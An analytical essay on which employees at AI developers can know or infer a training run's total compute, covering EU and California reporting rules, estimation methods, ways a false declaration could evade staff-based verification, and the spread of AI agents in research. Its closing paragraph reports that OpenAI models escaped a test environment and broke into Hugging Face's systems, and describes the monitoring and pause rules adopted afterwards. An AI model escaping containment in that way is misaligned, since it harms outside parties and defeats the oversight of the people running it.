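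Effective compute is compute adjusted for better training methods. If a new method needs only half as many operations for the same result, each operation counts double, and a fourfold increase in effective compute takes only twice the FLOP. Whoever applies the rule has to estimate the gain in efficiency and can't avoid knowing how many FLOP each of the two runs has used.

The tester can avoid knowing the total scale of the run. Suppose a rule requires new tests at four times the compute of the last tested model, which took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the methods haven't changed, tests are due at 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the new model has 400 billion active parameters and each step processes 16 million tokens, a step takes 3.84 × 10^19 FLOP, so the tests are due after about 2.1 million steps. Someone has to do this calculation, but the tester only needs to be told that a checkpoint is ready.

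Even from that message, a tester who knows the rule and the previous model's total can conclude that the new run has just reached 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer could prevent this by testing on fixed dates, earlier than the rule requires.

All three companies have revised their frameworks since, so the original intervals may no longer apply. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to review their published frameworks every year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The framework must also explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The relevant version for a list of roles that require knowing the total is the one in force during the run. If a developer replaces a compute trigger with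 a fixed schedule, the person who applied the trigger may no longer need to know the total compute.

### Who has to write the number down in Europe

European law makes knowing the total compute part of somebody's job. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), legislators amended the Act in 2026 and it will not take full effect until 2028. But the duties for general-purpose models already apply, and they became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, can now demand information and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

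The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies. Mätzler writes that the office expects developers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. For a large model, that check involves comparing its compute with the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

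The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the procedure:

1. Before starting the large pretraining run, the developer estimates the cumulative compute that the model will use.
2. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks.
3. If it doesn't, the developer keeps monitoring actual and expected use throughout the model's life, and notifies the Commission if the total reaches the threshold or is going to.
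4. The notification gives the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the developer arrived at it.
5. The developer documents its assumptions and how uncertain they are.

The duty to notify also covers open-source models with systemic risk, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* makes clear.

A compliance officer may therefore have to know the planned total before an on-call engineer has seen the first step. Erben and colleagues set out how a developer's knowledge improves as the run approaches:

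| Point in the project | Timing | What the developer knows | How good an estimate can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | Approximate parameter count, maximum available compute | Very uncertain |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | Rough parameter count, amount of data | Still rough |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and settings | More reliable |
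| Committing the chips | Up to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, reserved chips | Good |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | Actual compute used | Final |

The study describes the commitment of the chips as the best time to notify, because the estimate is good and the developer hasn't yet done most of the computing. The timings are approximate. Elsewhere, the study places this decision three to four weeks before training, and it acknowledges relying on limited data and informal conversations with company employees.

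Very few compliance staff have to see the FLOP figure. A lawyer who writes the copyright policy, which the Act also requires, can ignore it. The Code of Practice has developers divide risk management into four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers have to give the people responsible the resources they need, including access to information. This division doesn't determine who handles the FLOP figure, and a company could leave it to one engineer and the person who approves the notification, who both have to know it if the model crosses the threshold.

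### Why California's lawyers can manage without it

California's SB 53 also sets a threshold, 10^26 operations, so somebody has to compare the planned total with it. But the transparency report that a developer must publish with a new model doesn't have to include the result. The report must cover such things as the release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

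A lawyer preparing that report could work from a yes or no. If an engineer did the calculation and said the model was over the limit, the lawyer would know which rules applied without knowing whether the total was 1.1 × 10^26 or 10^27. A "yes" would still give the lawyer reason to doubt a European notification of 4 × 10^25 for the same model. New York's RAISE Act, which Kodama and Chen describe as similar apart from faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

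### Adding up the stages

The hardest part of a declaration may be finding all the compute it should include. One team may generate synthetic training data months before the run, a second may do the pretraining, and a third may improve the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. The teams may use different chips and keep separate records, so there might be no total until someone needs one for a regulator.

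That person also has to know which compute to count. The table compares the rules in the European Commission's guidelines, the proposal by Erben and colleagues, and SB 53.

| Use of computing | Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues' proposal | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded data | Doesn't count if other models could reuse the data | Not mentioned |
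| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Counts | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests of the model | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |

The guidelines also exclude forward passes repeated to save memory, so a developer that used 8 as the multiplier in the parameter formula should have used 6.

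The treatment of private synthetic data matters most here. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the guidelines count the computing used to generate all 100. A data engineer who knew only the size of the finished dataset would miss nine-tenths of that computing. Erben and colleagues would exclude it because the developer can reuse the data for other models, and because nobody can work out how much computing one sample took without knowing how many others the developer discarded. Both positions are reasonable, and they can produce different legal results for the same model.

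#### An invented example

In an invented example, a model has 50 billion active parameters, and a larger model with 100 billion generates some of its training data. Generating a token takes only the forward pass, so it counts as 2 operations per active parameter, compared with 6 for training on a token.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 100 billion × 10 trillion tokens | 2.0 × 10^24 |
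| Pretraining | 6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: attempting tasks | 2 × 50 billion × 24 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 6 × 50 billion × 5 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| **Total** | | **1.19 × 10^25** |

Each team could truthfully report that its own stage was well under the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Even pretraining and reinforcement learning together come to 9.9 × 10^24. The total crosses the threshold when somebody adds the compute used to generate synthetic data, so the Commission's guidelines require the developer to notify it, but Erben and colleagues' rules wouldn't.

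The same thing can happen under California's SB 53. If every stage were ten times as large, the stages listed in the law would total 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under its threshold of 10^26. Including the compute used to generate synthetic data would raise the total to 1.19 × 10^26, but it is unclear whether the law counts that compute.

An estimate of 9.2 × 10^24 for the invented model would be within the Commission's 30% margin of error, since adding 30% gives 1.2 × 10^25. A developer could therefore give an estimate below the threshold without lying, even though the true total was above it. A witness who knew the true total to two digits would show only that the estimate was too low.

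#### Why pretraining staff may know less than they used to

In the invented example, someone who knew only the pretraining figure would have half the total. Supervised fine-tuning is the part of post-training in which the model learns from example answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, Erben and colleagues put it at about 1% of pretraining compute, so the planners and engineers of that run could ignore it.

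That is less safe now. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for new reasoning methods tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at a hundredth of pretraining and grows at that rate, it matches pretraining in eight months. Epoch AI thought in September 2025 that such growth could last little more than a year, because post-training would by then take up much of the compute budget. Developers rarely publish the split, so the current share is uncertain. But where post-training uses a large share of the compute, the pretraining total that an on-call or data-loader engineer can calculate may be well below the figure the law asks for.

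Reinforcement learning staff can also underestimate the compute used in their own stage. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. By Erben and colleagues' figures, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move during self-play and only 10^11 to train on it. An engineer who counted just the training updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Language models don't search for each token in this way, so the imbalance is likely to be much smaller, but the person preparing the declaration still has to ask how much compute went into generating attempts as well as updating the model.

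The next table lists these roles. A developer could give several of them to one person, and in a small company the training lead might also add up the compute across stages.

| Role | Figures the job shows | Can the person work out the total? | Could they work without the figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who follows the run | Active parameters, test scores, step or token count | Yes for pretraining, if they have the token count or the batch size | Mostly, with numbered checkpoints and an expected curve |
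| Tester of the finished model, inside or outside the company | The model's behaviour, sometimes its activations | No | Yes |
| Person who applies a compute trigger | Compute of the current run and the last tested model | Sees it for the run so far | No |
| Engineer who reports on one stage | Compute of that stage | Only if the other stages are small | They need their own stage's figures but not the others |
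| Person who prepares a European notification | Compute of every stage | Sees it | No |
| Lawyer who applies SB 53 | Whether the model exceeds 10^26 operations | Only a lower limit | Yes |

### How far a regulator can check the declaration

The Commission lets developers choose between the two formulas. Erben and colleagues would require both and take the geometric mean of the results (the square root of their product). For Llama 3.1 405B, the two results are 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and their geometric mean is 4.1 × 10^25, close to the detailed figure of 4.06 × 10^25. Requiring both calculations would also involve more staff, since the people who know the token count may not know the GPU-hours.

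If the two counts differed by more than a factor of 10, Erben and colleagues would treat that as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. This test is very loose, because honest counts usually differ by a factor of about 1.4. A regulator could ask about much smaller gaps and request the figures behind each count. It could also make a third estimate from the energy used in training, which developers must include in their technical documentation.

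All these checks rely on the developer's own documents, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent set of false documents could pass. Records from a cloud provider would be more independent, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

Compliance staff can't avoid knowing the declared total, but they depend on figures from other teams and may never see the true one. Suppose Meta had wanted to declare only 8 × 10^24 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. It could have given its compliance officer a token count of 3.3 trillion instead of 15.6 trillion, and 6.5 million GPU-hours instead of 30.84 million. These false figures would have been as consistent with each other as the real ones are, so the officer could have signed the notification in good faith. A data-loader engineer would have recognised that the token count was wrong, and whoever had booked the chips would have recognised that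 the GPU-hours were.

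## Which of these roles also understand what the run is for

A compliance officer who signs a false notification knows exactly which model it concerns. A technician at the data centre may watch the power meter for the same run and not know that anyone is training a model. What a run is "for" can mean several things, so it helps to ask four questions:

1. Is this the training of a general AI model at all, or some other large job?
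2. Does the developer intend it to be its strongest model?
3. Who will use the model, and for what?
4. Does the run break a rule or contradict a declaration?

Staff can know one fact about a run without knowing the others. An engineer who watches the loss fall knows that a model is in training, but may not know whether it is the company's next flagship or a cheaper model for phones. A researcher may know that it is the flagship without knowing that the company has promised it to an army. The executive who negotiated that contract may not know that the run has used twice as much computing power as the company declared.

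### Recognising a training run

An on-call engineer can tell that a job is training a model without being told. The log shows the loss at every step, and over the weeks the loss falls, quickly at first and then slowly. A program that serves a finished model to customers normally logs no loss, because it has no correct next token to compare its prediction with. The engineer also sees all the chips exchange results at every step, and restarts the job from checkpoints that contain optimiser state, which only a model in training needs.

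A cloud provider's staff can reach the same conclusion without the log. Heim and colleagues list the signs of a frontier-scale run: tens of thousands of chips, a fairly constant workload, the communication patterns of a model divided among many machines, and little traffic to the internet. The number of chips and hours isn't enough to identify a training run, because a customer could use the same reservation to run a finished model for the public. Staff can't tell from any of these measurements what the customer wants the model for, so the provider has to ask, and they know only what the customer chooses to tell them.

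Power engineers may recognise training from a site's power draw, which can rise and fall in a regular rhythm because chips draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, point out that data-centre and grid operators already have to manage these swings. In their simulations, a program that tracked the rhythm detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. It also raised a false alarm in 1% of five-minute recordings without a large run, which would be about three false alarms a day at a site that mainly served customers.

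Those simulated runs repeated their cycle every 0.7 to 2 seconds. Steps in the large ByteDance and Meta runs took 8 to 20 seconds, so their rhythm was probably slower, or more complicated because chips also exchange data within a step. Other kinds of computing with a similar rhythm would also trigger the program.

Workloads are easier to distinguish when power is measured closer to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip while it ran 17 open models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, the use of a finished model and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power draw changes when the optimiser updates the weights. But the only training they recorded was further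 training of existing models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could distinguish training a new frontier model from customising an old one.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that training and use could become harder to separate as developers spend more computing on finished models and on adapting them. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because a model attempting tasks during training runs the same forward passes as one answering customers. An engineer who can read the job's code will still be able to tell which is happening, but a technician with only a power meter may not.

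### Which model it is and who will use it

Staff can be wrong to assume that the largest job on a cluster is the company's next flagship. GPT-5 was probably a smaller run than GPT-4.5, and a huge run under a code name might be a model that the company will use only to generate training data for smaller ones. The training lead knows what the model is for, and evaluators can find out by comparing its scores with those of the last model. An on-call engineer has to rely on what colleagues say.

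In an ordinary company, staff can learn a lot from colleagues about what a run is for. Using developers' own lists, Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Most of them presumably knew that they were working on their company's most important model. The lists probably leave out many data-centre, supplier and product staff, who may also have known.

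It is harder to know who will use the model, partly because the company may not have decided. Months after pretraining, it can still choose to sell a general model to programmers, keep it for its own research or adapt it for an army. Training leads know something about the expected use because it affects the model's size.

The data mixture also gives clues about what the run is for. A large share of code suggests that the company wants a model for programmers, and a lot of Arabic text suggests that it expects Arabic-speaking users. But a mixture lead couldn't tell a model for ordinary programmers from one for breaking into computer networks, because both would learn from much the same code.

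Post-training staff get closer to knowing what the run is for, since they choose the example answers and tasks the model learns from and help decide which requests it should refuse. Evaluators can infer something from the tests they run. Requests to test the model on customer complaints and on finding targets in satellite photographs imply different customers. But developers also test for uses they want to prevent, so an evaluator who tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon shouldn't conclude that anyone intends to use it for that.

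The table shows what each role would probably know if the developer gave documents only to people who needed them. The last column concerns a declaration that understates the total.

| Role | Is a general model in training? | Is it the developer's strongest? | Who will use it, and for what? | Could they see that the declared total is false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training lead | Yes, the lead plans the run | Yes, the lead sets its size and aims | In outline, because use affects size | Yes, if they see the declaration |
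| Scaling-law researcher | Yes, though perhaps only from the small runs | A guess | No, the loss is no guide to the customers | No |
| Compute allocator | Usually, unless the request hides it | Often, from the priority it gets | Only if the request explains it | Roughly, with the declaration |
| Runtime or on-call engineer | Yes, from the loss and the communication between chips | A guess from its size | No | Yes, with the declaration, if the gap is large enough |
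| Checkpoint engineer | Yes, from the optimiser state | A guess from its size | No | Yes, with the declaration, if the gap is large enough |
| Storage engineer | Perhaps, from file names; otherwise only that a job is writing a great deal | No | No | Rarely |
| Network or data-centre staff | Perhaps, from traffic or power | No | No | Rarely |
| Cloud provider's staff | Usually, from chips, traffic and workload | A guess from its size | Only what the customer tells them | Roughly, with the declaration |
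| Person preparing one data source | Yes, but not which model | No | A hint from the subject of the text | No |
| Mixture lead | Yes | Usually, from the token budget and plans | Partly, from the languages and subjects | Only with the active parameters and the declaration |
| Post-training staff | Yes | Usually, from its results | Yes, as far as the company has decided | Only for their own stage |
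| Evaluator | Yes | Yes, from its scores | Partly, from the tests | Only if they follow the run and see the declaration |
| Person preparing the notification | Yes | Usually | In outline, from the documentation | Not if colleagues supply false figures |

### What workers at Oak Ridge knew

People can work on an enormous project for years without learning its purpose. The best-documented case is the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. Its plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare form that a bomb needs, from the more common uranium-238.

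Nobody at Oak Ridge could miss the scale. The site covered 59,000 acres and by the end of the war used a seventh of the country's electricity, according to the US Department of Energy's official history. Tennessee's governor didn't receive official notice until July 1943, months after construction had begun, and even then nobody told him the purpose, writes Ray Smith, the historian of Y-12, one of the plants. After the bombing of Hiroshima, President Truman said that more than 65,000 people were operating the plants and that "Few know what they have been producing" (Teaching American History, *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb*). The workers saw great quantities of material go in and nothing come out, and many learned from the radio what they had been working on.

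The Army arranged the work to keep it that way. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes rules that allowed each worker only the information needed for the job. Where possible, managers organised employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. They also split up the plants' blueprints and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers, so that the purchases wouldn't reveal the project's purpose.

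At Y-12, young women, many of them just out of high school, operated the calutrons, machines that separated uranium with magnets. In Y-12's *Both construction and operations continue to increase*, one of them, Gladys Owens, recalls that at the end of her training a man in authority told the class, "I can only tell you how to do it," and added that God should help them if the enemy got it first. Some of the women cried when they first saw the giant pumps and cranes.

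As the uranium became purer, engineers adjusted the meters so that the operators could always aim for the same reading without needing to know the purity. The reading replaced the real figure, just as a progress bar can show 62% instead of a step number. The operators still did their work well. According to the Department of Energy's *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"* (2018), only people with advanced degrees in physics or engineering had run the calutrons at Berkeley, where scientists developed them, but the young women did better than a group of scientists in a contest.

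Other people at the same plant guessed the secret almost at once. Donald Ross, a newly graduated chemist, arrived in June 1943 with a group of six to ten people, including several engineers. Their instructors described only the process the group would work on, and everyone used code letters, so Ross never heard the word "uranium" during the war. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Donald Ross's Interview*, he recalls that on the first or second night the group sat down in a dormitory room with a physics textbook that anyone could buy. By the end of the evening they had worked out what they were doing and why.

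Ross and Owens were both speaking about 60 years later, so the details may not be exact, but their accounts are consistent. Ross later helped the calutron operators keep their readings right, so he worked with the same machines they did. He could explain them because he and his friends had studied science and engineering, and most of the operators hadn't.

Some people were in between, such as the chemist William Wilcox, who worked with uranium at Y-12 but had to call it "Tuballoy" under threat of imprisonment, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*. The project's badge colors reflected these differences. According to the museum, construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges and knew little beyond their own jobs, while leading scientists and engineers wore white ones and generally knew that the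 goal was a bomb.

Nobody can say exactly how many people knew. PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* quotes a 1945 estimate from *Life* magazine that perhaps a thousand people knew the work involved atoms and no more than a few dozen knew its full meaning. PBS adds that none of the workers at Oak Ridge knew what they were doing, which can't be right if Ross's account is even roughly true. The magazine's numbers may also be too low, since people who had guessed the secret had good reason to keep quiet.

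Most AI engineers are more like Ross than the calutron operators. In 1943 nobody had seen a plant like Y-12, so its size didn't reveal what it made. Today companies publish papers about training models on tens of thousands of GPUs and advertise for people to do it. Anyone who can repair a training run knows what large clusters are commonly used for, and would recognise a loss curve even if the project had a code name. A developer might be able to hide from an electrician that it was training a model, but could hardly hide it from a runtime engineer.

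Recognising a training run would reveal less about its use, though. Once Ross's group understood that the plant was separating uranium during a war, they could easily guess its purpose. An engineer who works out that a cluster is training a large language model still doesn't know whether schoolchildren, programmers or soldiers will use the model.

### When everyone knows about the run

The managers at Oak Ridge had to hide what the plants were making, but a developer that understates a training total can be open about almost everything else. It can announce the model and let hundreds of employees celebrate the release, as long as the people who know the true total don't compare it with the declared one.

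Staff in a secret data centre might wonder about the secrecy, but such a run need not look suspicious to them. It is legal to train a model above the European threshold if the developer notifies the Commission and meets its other duties. An engineer who works out that a run has used 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore can't recognise a violation without also knowing what the company told the Commission.

How many people could notice a breach depends on the rule. Baker and colleagues say states might want to verify rules such as military limits and compulsory tests for dangerous abilities. The run's total scale may not matter for those rules.

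| Rule | What a person must know to see a breach | Who is likely to know it |
|---|---|---|
| No run may exceed a fixed total | The true total and the limit | Training leads; runtime and on-call engineers who do the calculation |
| Developers must report runs above a threshold | The true total, the threshold and whether the developer reported the run | Training leads and notification staff, if they have the true figures |
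| Developers must declare the correct total | The true total, the declared total and which computing counts | A few people who see both figures |
| Nobody may train a model for a banned use | The intended use | Executives and post-training staff, perhaps evaluators |
| Developers must test a model before release | Whether anyone ran the tests and when the release took place | Evaluators and compliance staff |

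An on-call engineer could learn a fixed limit from a newspaper and see from the training log that the run had passed it. A duty to declare the correct total is harder for staff to check. Suppose a 100-day run on 98,000 GPUs has a true total of 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, but the developer declares 2.0 × 10^26. An engineer who doesn't know the MFU can only place the total between 1.7 and 5.0 × 10^26, so the false figure would seem plausible. An engineer whose dashboard shows the MFU can calculate the true total, which is 65% above the declared figure and well outside a 30% margin of error.

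Neither engineer would believe a declaration of 1.0 × 10^26, because it would be too low. But their jobs don't require them to see the declaration, and California's public transparency reports may leave the figure out.

People who do know both numbers can also wrongly suspect a breach. Compute totals calculated from hardware and from parameter counts often differ, even when both are calculated honestly, and an engineer who doesn't know which computing the law counts may get a total that differs from a correct declaration.

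This is a problem for verification that relies on staff. Baker and colleagues explain that it works because large groups find it hard to collude without somebody talking, but a false declaration may need only a small group. Suppose that 500 people know about a run, 60 of them could work out its total scale, and five have seen the declaration. If only two people are in both of those smaller groups, only those two have to lie. The other 498 can answer every question honestly without revealing the violation, because none of them knows about it.

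Those two probably also have the most to lose. They might be, for example, the executive who ordered the false figure and the training lead who supplied it. The other 58 could work out the total, but they haven't seen the declaration and have no reason to think the total matters. They could recognise the discrepancy if a verifier let them see the declaration in confidence, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

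## How far secrecy and automation can reduce the number who know

A developer can lower the counts of 500, 60 and 5 people in that example by showing the run's figures to fewer staff or by automating work that staff used to do. Leading developers already do both, mostly to protect trade secrets and speed up research.

### What developers keep from their own staff

Anthropic has restricted information inside the company since at least 2023. That year its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described on the Dwarkesh Podcast "compute multipliers", design changes that make training more efficient and so have the same effect as extra computing. Anthropic told people about a particular multiplier only if they needed it, so very few could leak them all, though more could leak one. Amodei compared this to the practice of intelligence services and said that a company of 1,000 people who all knew every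 secret would certainly have both a leaker and a spy.

These restrictions protect training methods, but they don't hide the size of a run. An on-call engineer who has never heard of a particular multiplier can still calculate the right total from the chips and step numbers. Amodei also said that some secrets fit into a one-line equation. A training total is even shorter, so anyone who has seen it can remember it.

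OpenAI's restrictions seem to go further. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report on "tenting", which lets only staff admitted to a project see its code and data. One tented project was the reasoning model o1, code-named Strawberry, whose team could discuss it only with colleagues who had clearance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", though the company later began to admit people only to the parts they needed. The restrictions made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development.

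An all-or-nothing tent reduces the number of people who know about a project, but everyone inside can presumably learn its scale. The later, more selective version could restrict the parameter count and the token count to different people on the same project. Neither article mentions training totals or whether engineers need clearance to repair a tented project's jobs. If they don't need clearance, they may still see the chip count and step number of a run whose purpose they don't know.

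Most technical staff probably still know a great deal. Buck and Anders estimate in *How useful is the information you get*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that being a technical employee closes more than half the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the company's chief executive. Their estimate is a guess informed by conversations with staff, and it concerns knowledge useful for safety, so it may not hold for FLOP figures.

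Buck and Anders also point out that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months. Many employees can therefore keep a shared secret for most of a year, so a verifier can't conclude much from the absence of leaks. However, Buck writes that researchers at these companies occasionally volunteer what seem to be important trade secrets.

### Why GPT-4.5 needed people who could see across teams

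Restricting information hinders a project more when one team often needs to know what another is doing. In April 2025 OpenAI published a discussion of this kind of work among three people who built GPT-4.5. Alex Paino led the machine-learning side of pretraining, Amin Tootoonchian was the chief system architect, and Daniel Selsam worked on data efficiency and algorithms.

According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, work on GPT-4.5 began about two years before its release, when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming. *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a series of large trial runs that started a year before the real one. The team started with GPT-4's settings, which they knew were stable, and added new features one at a time, because a change that helps a small model can stop helping, or do harm, in a larger one.

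Six to nine months before the launch, the machine-learning and systems teams began designing the model together. They chose the shapes of its calculations to suit the chips and adapted the system to the model's needs. People on both teams must have learned a good deal about the model's size and the machines that would train it. Like the person who divides a model among the chips, they needed only one more figure to calculate the run's total scale.

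OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single cluster had enough chips. The engineers who made the clusters work together had to plan for all of them, as Meta's engineers did for its job across four buildings.

The team launched the run with many problems unsolved because fixing them first would have taken too long. Hardware failures were much more common at the start than later. Some of the changes engineers made during the run helped more than they expected. One of the three speakers recalled that the estimated finish on the team's status tracker moved from about two years away to something tangible. Anyone who saw that tracker knew roughly how long the run would last, which is an input to the hardware formula.

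One fault from the run shows why it can be useful for engineers to see one another's problems. PyTorch, an open-source library that many developers use to build models, has a function called torch.sum, which adds up a list of numbers. The search for the fault went like this:

1. Engineers saw several problems that looked unrelated. One was a crash that happened only once every hundred or thousand steps, which they could easily have ignored.
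2. They voted on the likeliest cause. They first suspected OpenAI's own, more complicated code, and the true cause got the fewest votes.
3. Someone who was reading through the code noticed a path that most PyTorch users would never trigger but the GPT-4.5 run did.
4. On that path, which the program took only for certain distributions of data, torch.sum accessed the wrong part of the computer's memory.
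5. Engineers corrected the code, and the seemingly separate problems all disappeared.

If OpenAI had given each problem to a separate team that couldn't see the others' logs, each team would probably have looked for a cause in its own code. None would have had much reason to suspect a basic addition function. Dividing information this way would therefore make some faults last longer.

But the episode doesn't show that hundreds of people need to know a run's total. Someone found the fault by reading the code, which doesn't require knowing the token budget. A few people with access to everything could have found it too. It is also a single, surprising case, so it doesn't show how often faults cross team boundaries.

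Unclear signals may be a better argument for sharing the figures. The team said that about half the readings that looked really bad turned out to be fine, and Deciphr AI quotes one member comparing the work to reading tea leaves. Judging such a reading requires knowing the model's size and the run's planned length, but a few people who know both can do that for everyone else.

### Why five to ten people could retrain GPT-4

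In the same discussion, Paino estimated that OpenAI could now train GPT-4 again with five to ten people, Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* reports. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. The original GPT-4 had also taken hundreds, judging by its list of 287 contributors, so repeating it would take roughly 30 to 60 times fewer people.

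Paino had some experience to base this on, since OpenAI had used much of what it developed for GPT-4.5 to train GPT-4o, a model of about GPT-4's quality, with a much smaller team. Selsam added that a task becomes "immensely easier" once you know that someone else has done it.

The estimate of five to ten people assumes that the team already has a working recipe. They would know which settings work and could use software that others had written and debugged. They would presumably also have a prepared dataset and a working cluster. The estimate excludes the people who built all of that, the data-centre technicians, network engineers and cloud staff who would keep the machines running, and the evaluators and compliance staff. As far as is known, OpenAI has never tried a full repeat with so few people.

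A new frontier run is usually larger than any the company has done before. New faults appear at that scale, and the old recipe may stop working. GPT-4.5 is therefore a better guide to such a run than Paino's estimate.

The estimate matters more for rules with a fixed threshold. The European limit of 10^25 FLOP stays the same while developers get better at runs of that size, so they need fewer people to cross it every year. A verifier should expect a record-breaking run to involve hundreds of people, but an undeclared run just above the threshold might involve only a few dozen, including those who maintain the machines.

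A smaller team would give the verifier fewer potential witnesses, but each would know more. In a team of ten, the same person might choose the learning rate, watch the loss and restart failed jobs, so nearly everyone would see the run's total scale or could work it out. In the earlier example, only 60 of 500 people could do that.

A smaller group might also be less willing to talk. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are, because that depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. A developer can choose ten people for their loyalty much more easily than 500.

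### What AI agents already do

Software already restarts most jobs after hardware faults. AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, have begun to do the harder work previously left to people.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) describes a coding model that helped create itself. Researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to monitor and debug the model's training run. Codex tracked patterns during training, proposed fixes and built tools that let researchers compare the new model's behaviour with that of earlier ones. An on-call engineer or an evaluator would once have done much of this.

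Anthropic has tested its model Claude on similar problems. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Maker's Code* describes a study of real working sessions from January to March 2026, in which researchers and Claude worked on open-ended questions such as why a training run kept crashing. A separate Claude model judged whether the researcher or Claude had suggested the better next step, and Claude won a meaningful share of the comparisons. The judge may favour suggestions from another Claude model, so the result is less reliable than a count of repaired runs would be.

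Agents can also do some research on their own. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They closed 97% of the task's performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Projects like this reduce the need for people who run small experiments, but those people rarely needed to know the scale of the largest run. The same is true of many programmers, so the 80% figure is a poor measure of how far automation has reduced the number who know the scale.

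OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives the most detailed picture of a whole research organisation. By mid-August, agents there worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures the work handed to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. The figure includes the hours agents spend on work that fails.

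OpenAI found that its researchers' use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs had grown notably since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of use. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

Automation can also reduce what staff hear about one another's work. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team has stopped holding office hours because agents answer the questions. Staff who helped with other teams' failed jobs may have learned in passing how large those jobs were. They probably learn less of this when the questions go to an agent, even if nobody intends to keep anything secret.

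Automation may replace junior staff first. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that the company's GPT-5.6 model was preferable to a human research intern for most tasks (*Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*). But interns seldom need to know a training run's total scale, so replacing them would only slightly reduce the number of people who must know it.

At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Someone who decides whether to scale up a run has to know its current scale.

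Safety rules have also created work for people. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the monitoring OpenAI introduced afterwards. Automated monitors must alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must pause the run. They don't need to know the run's total scale to do this, but more people now know that a particular run is under way and can find out when it stopped.

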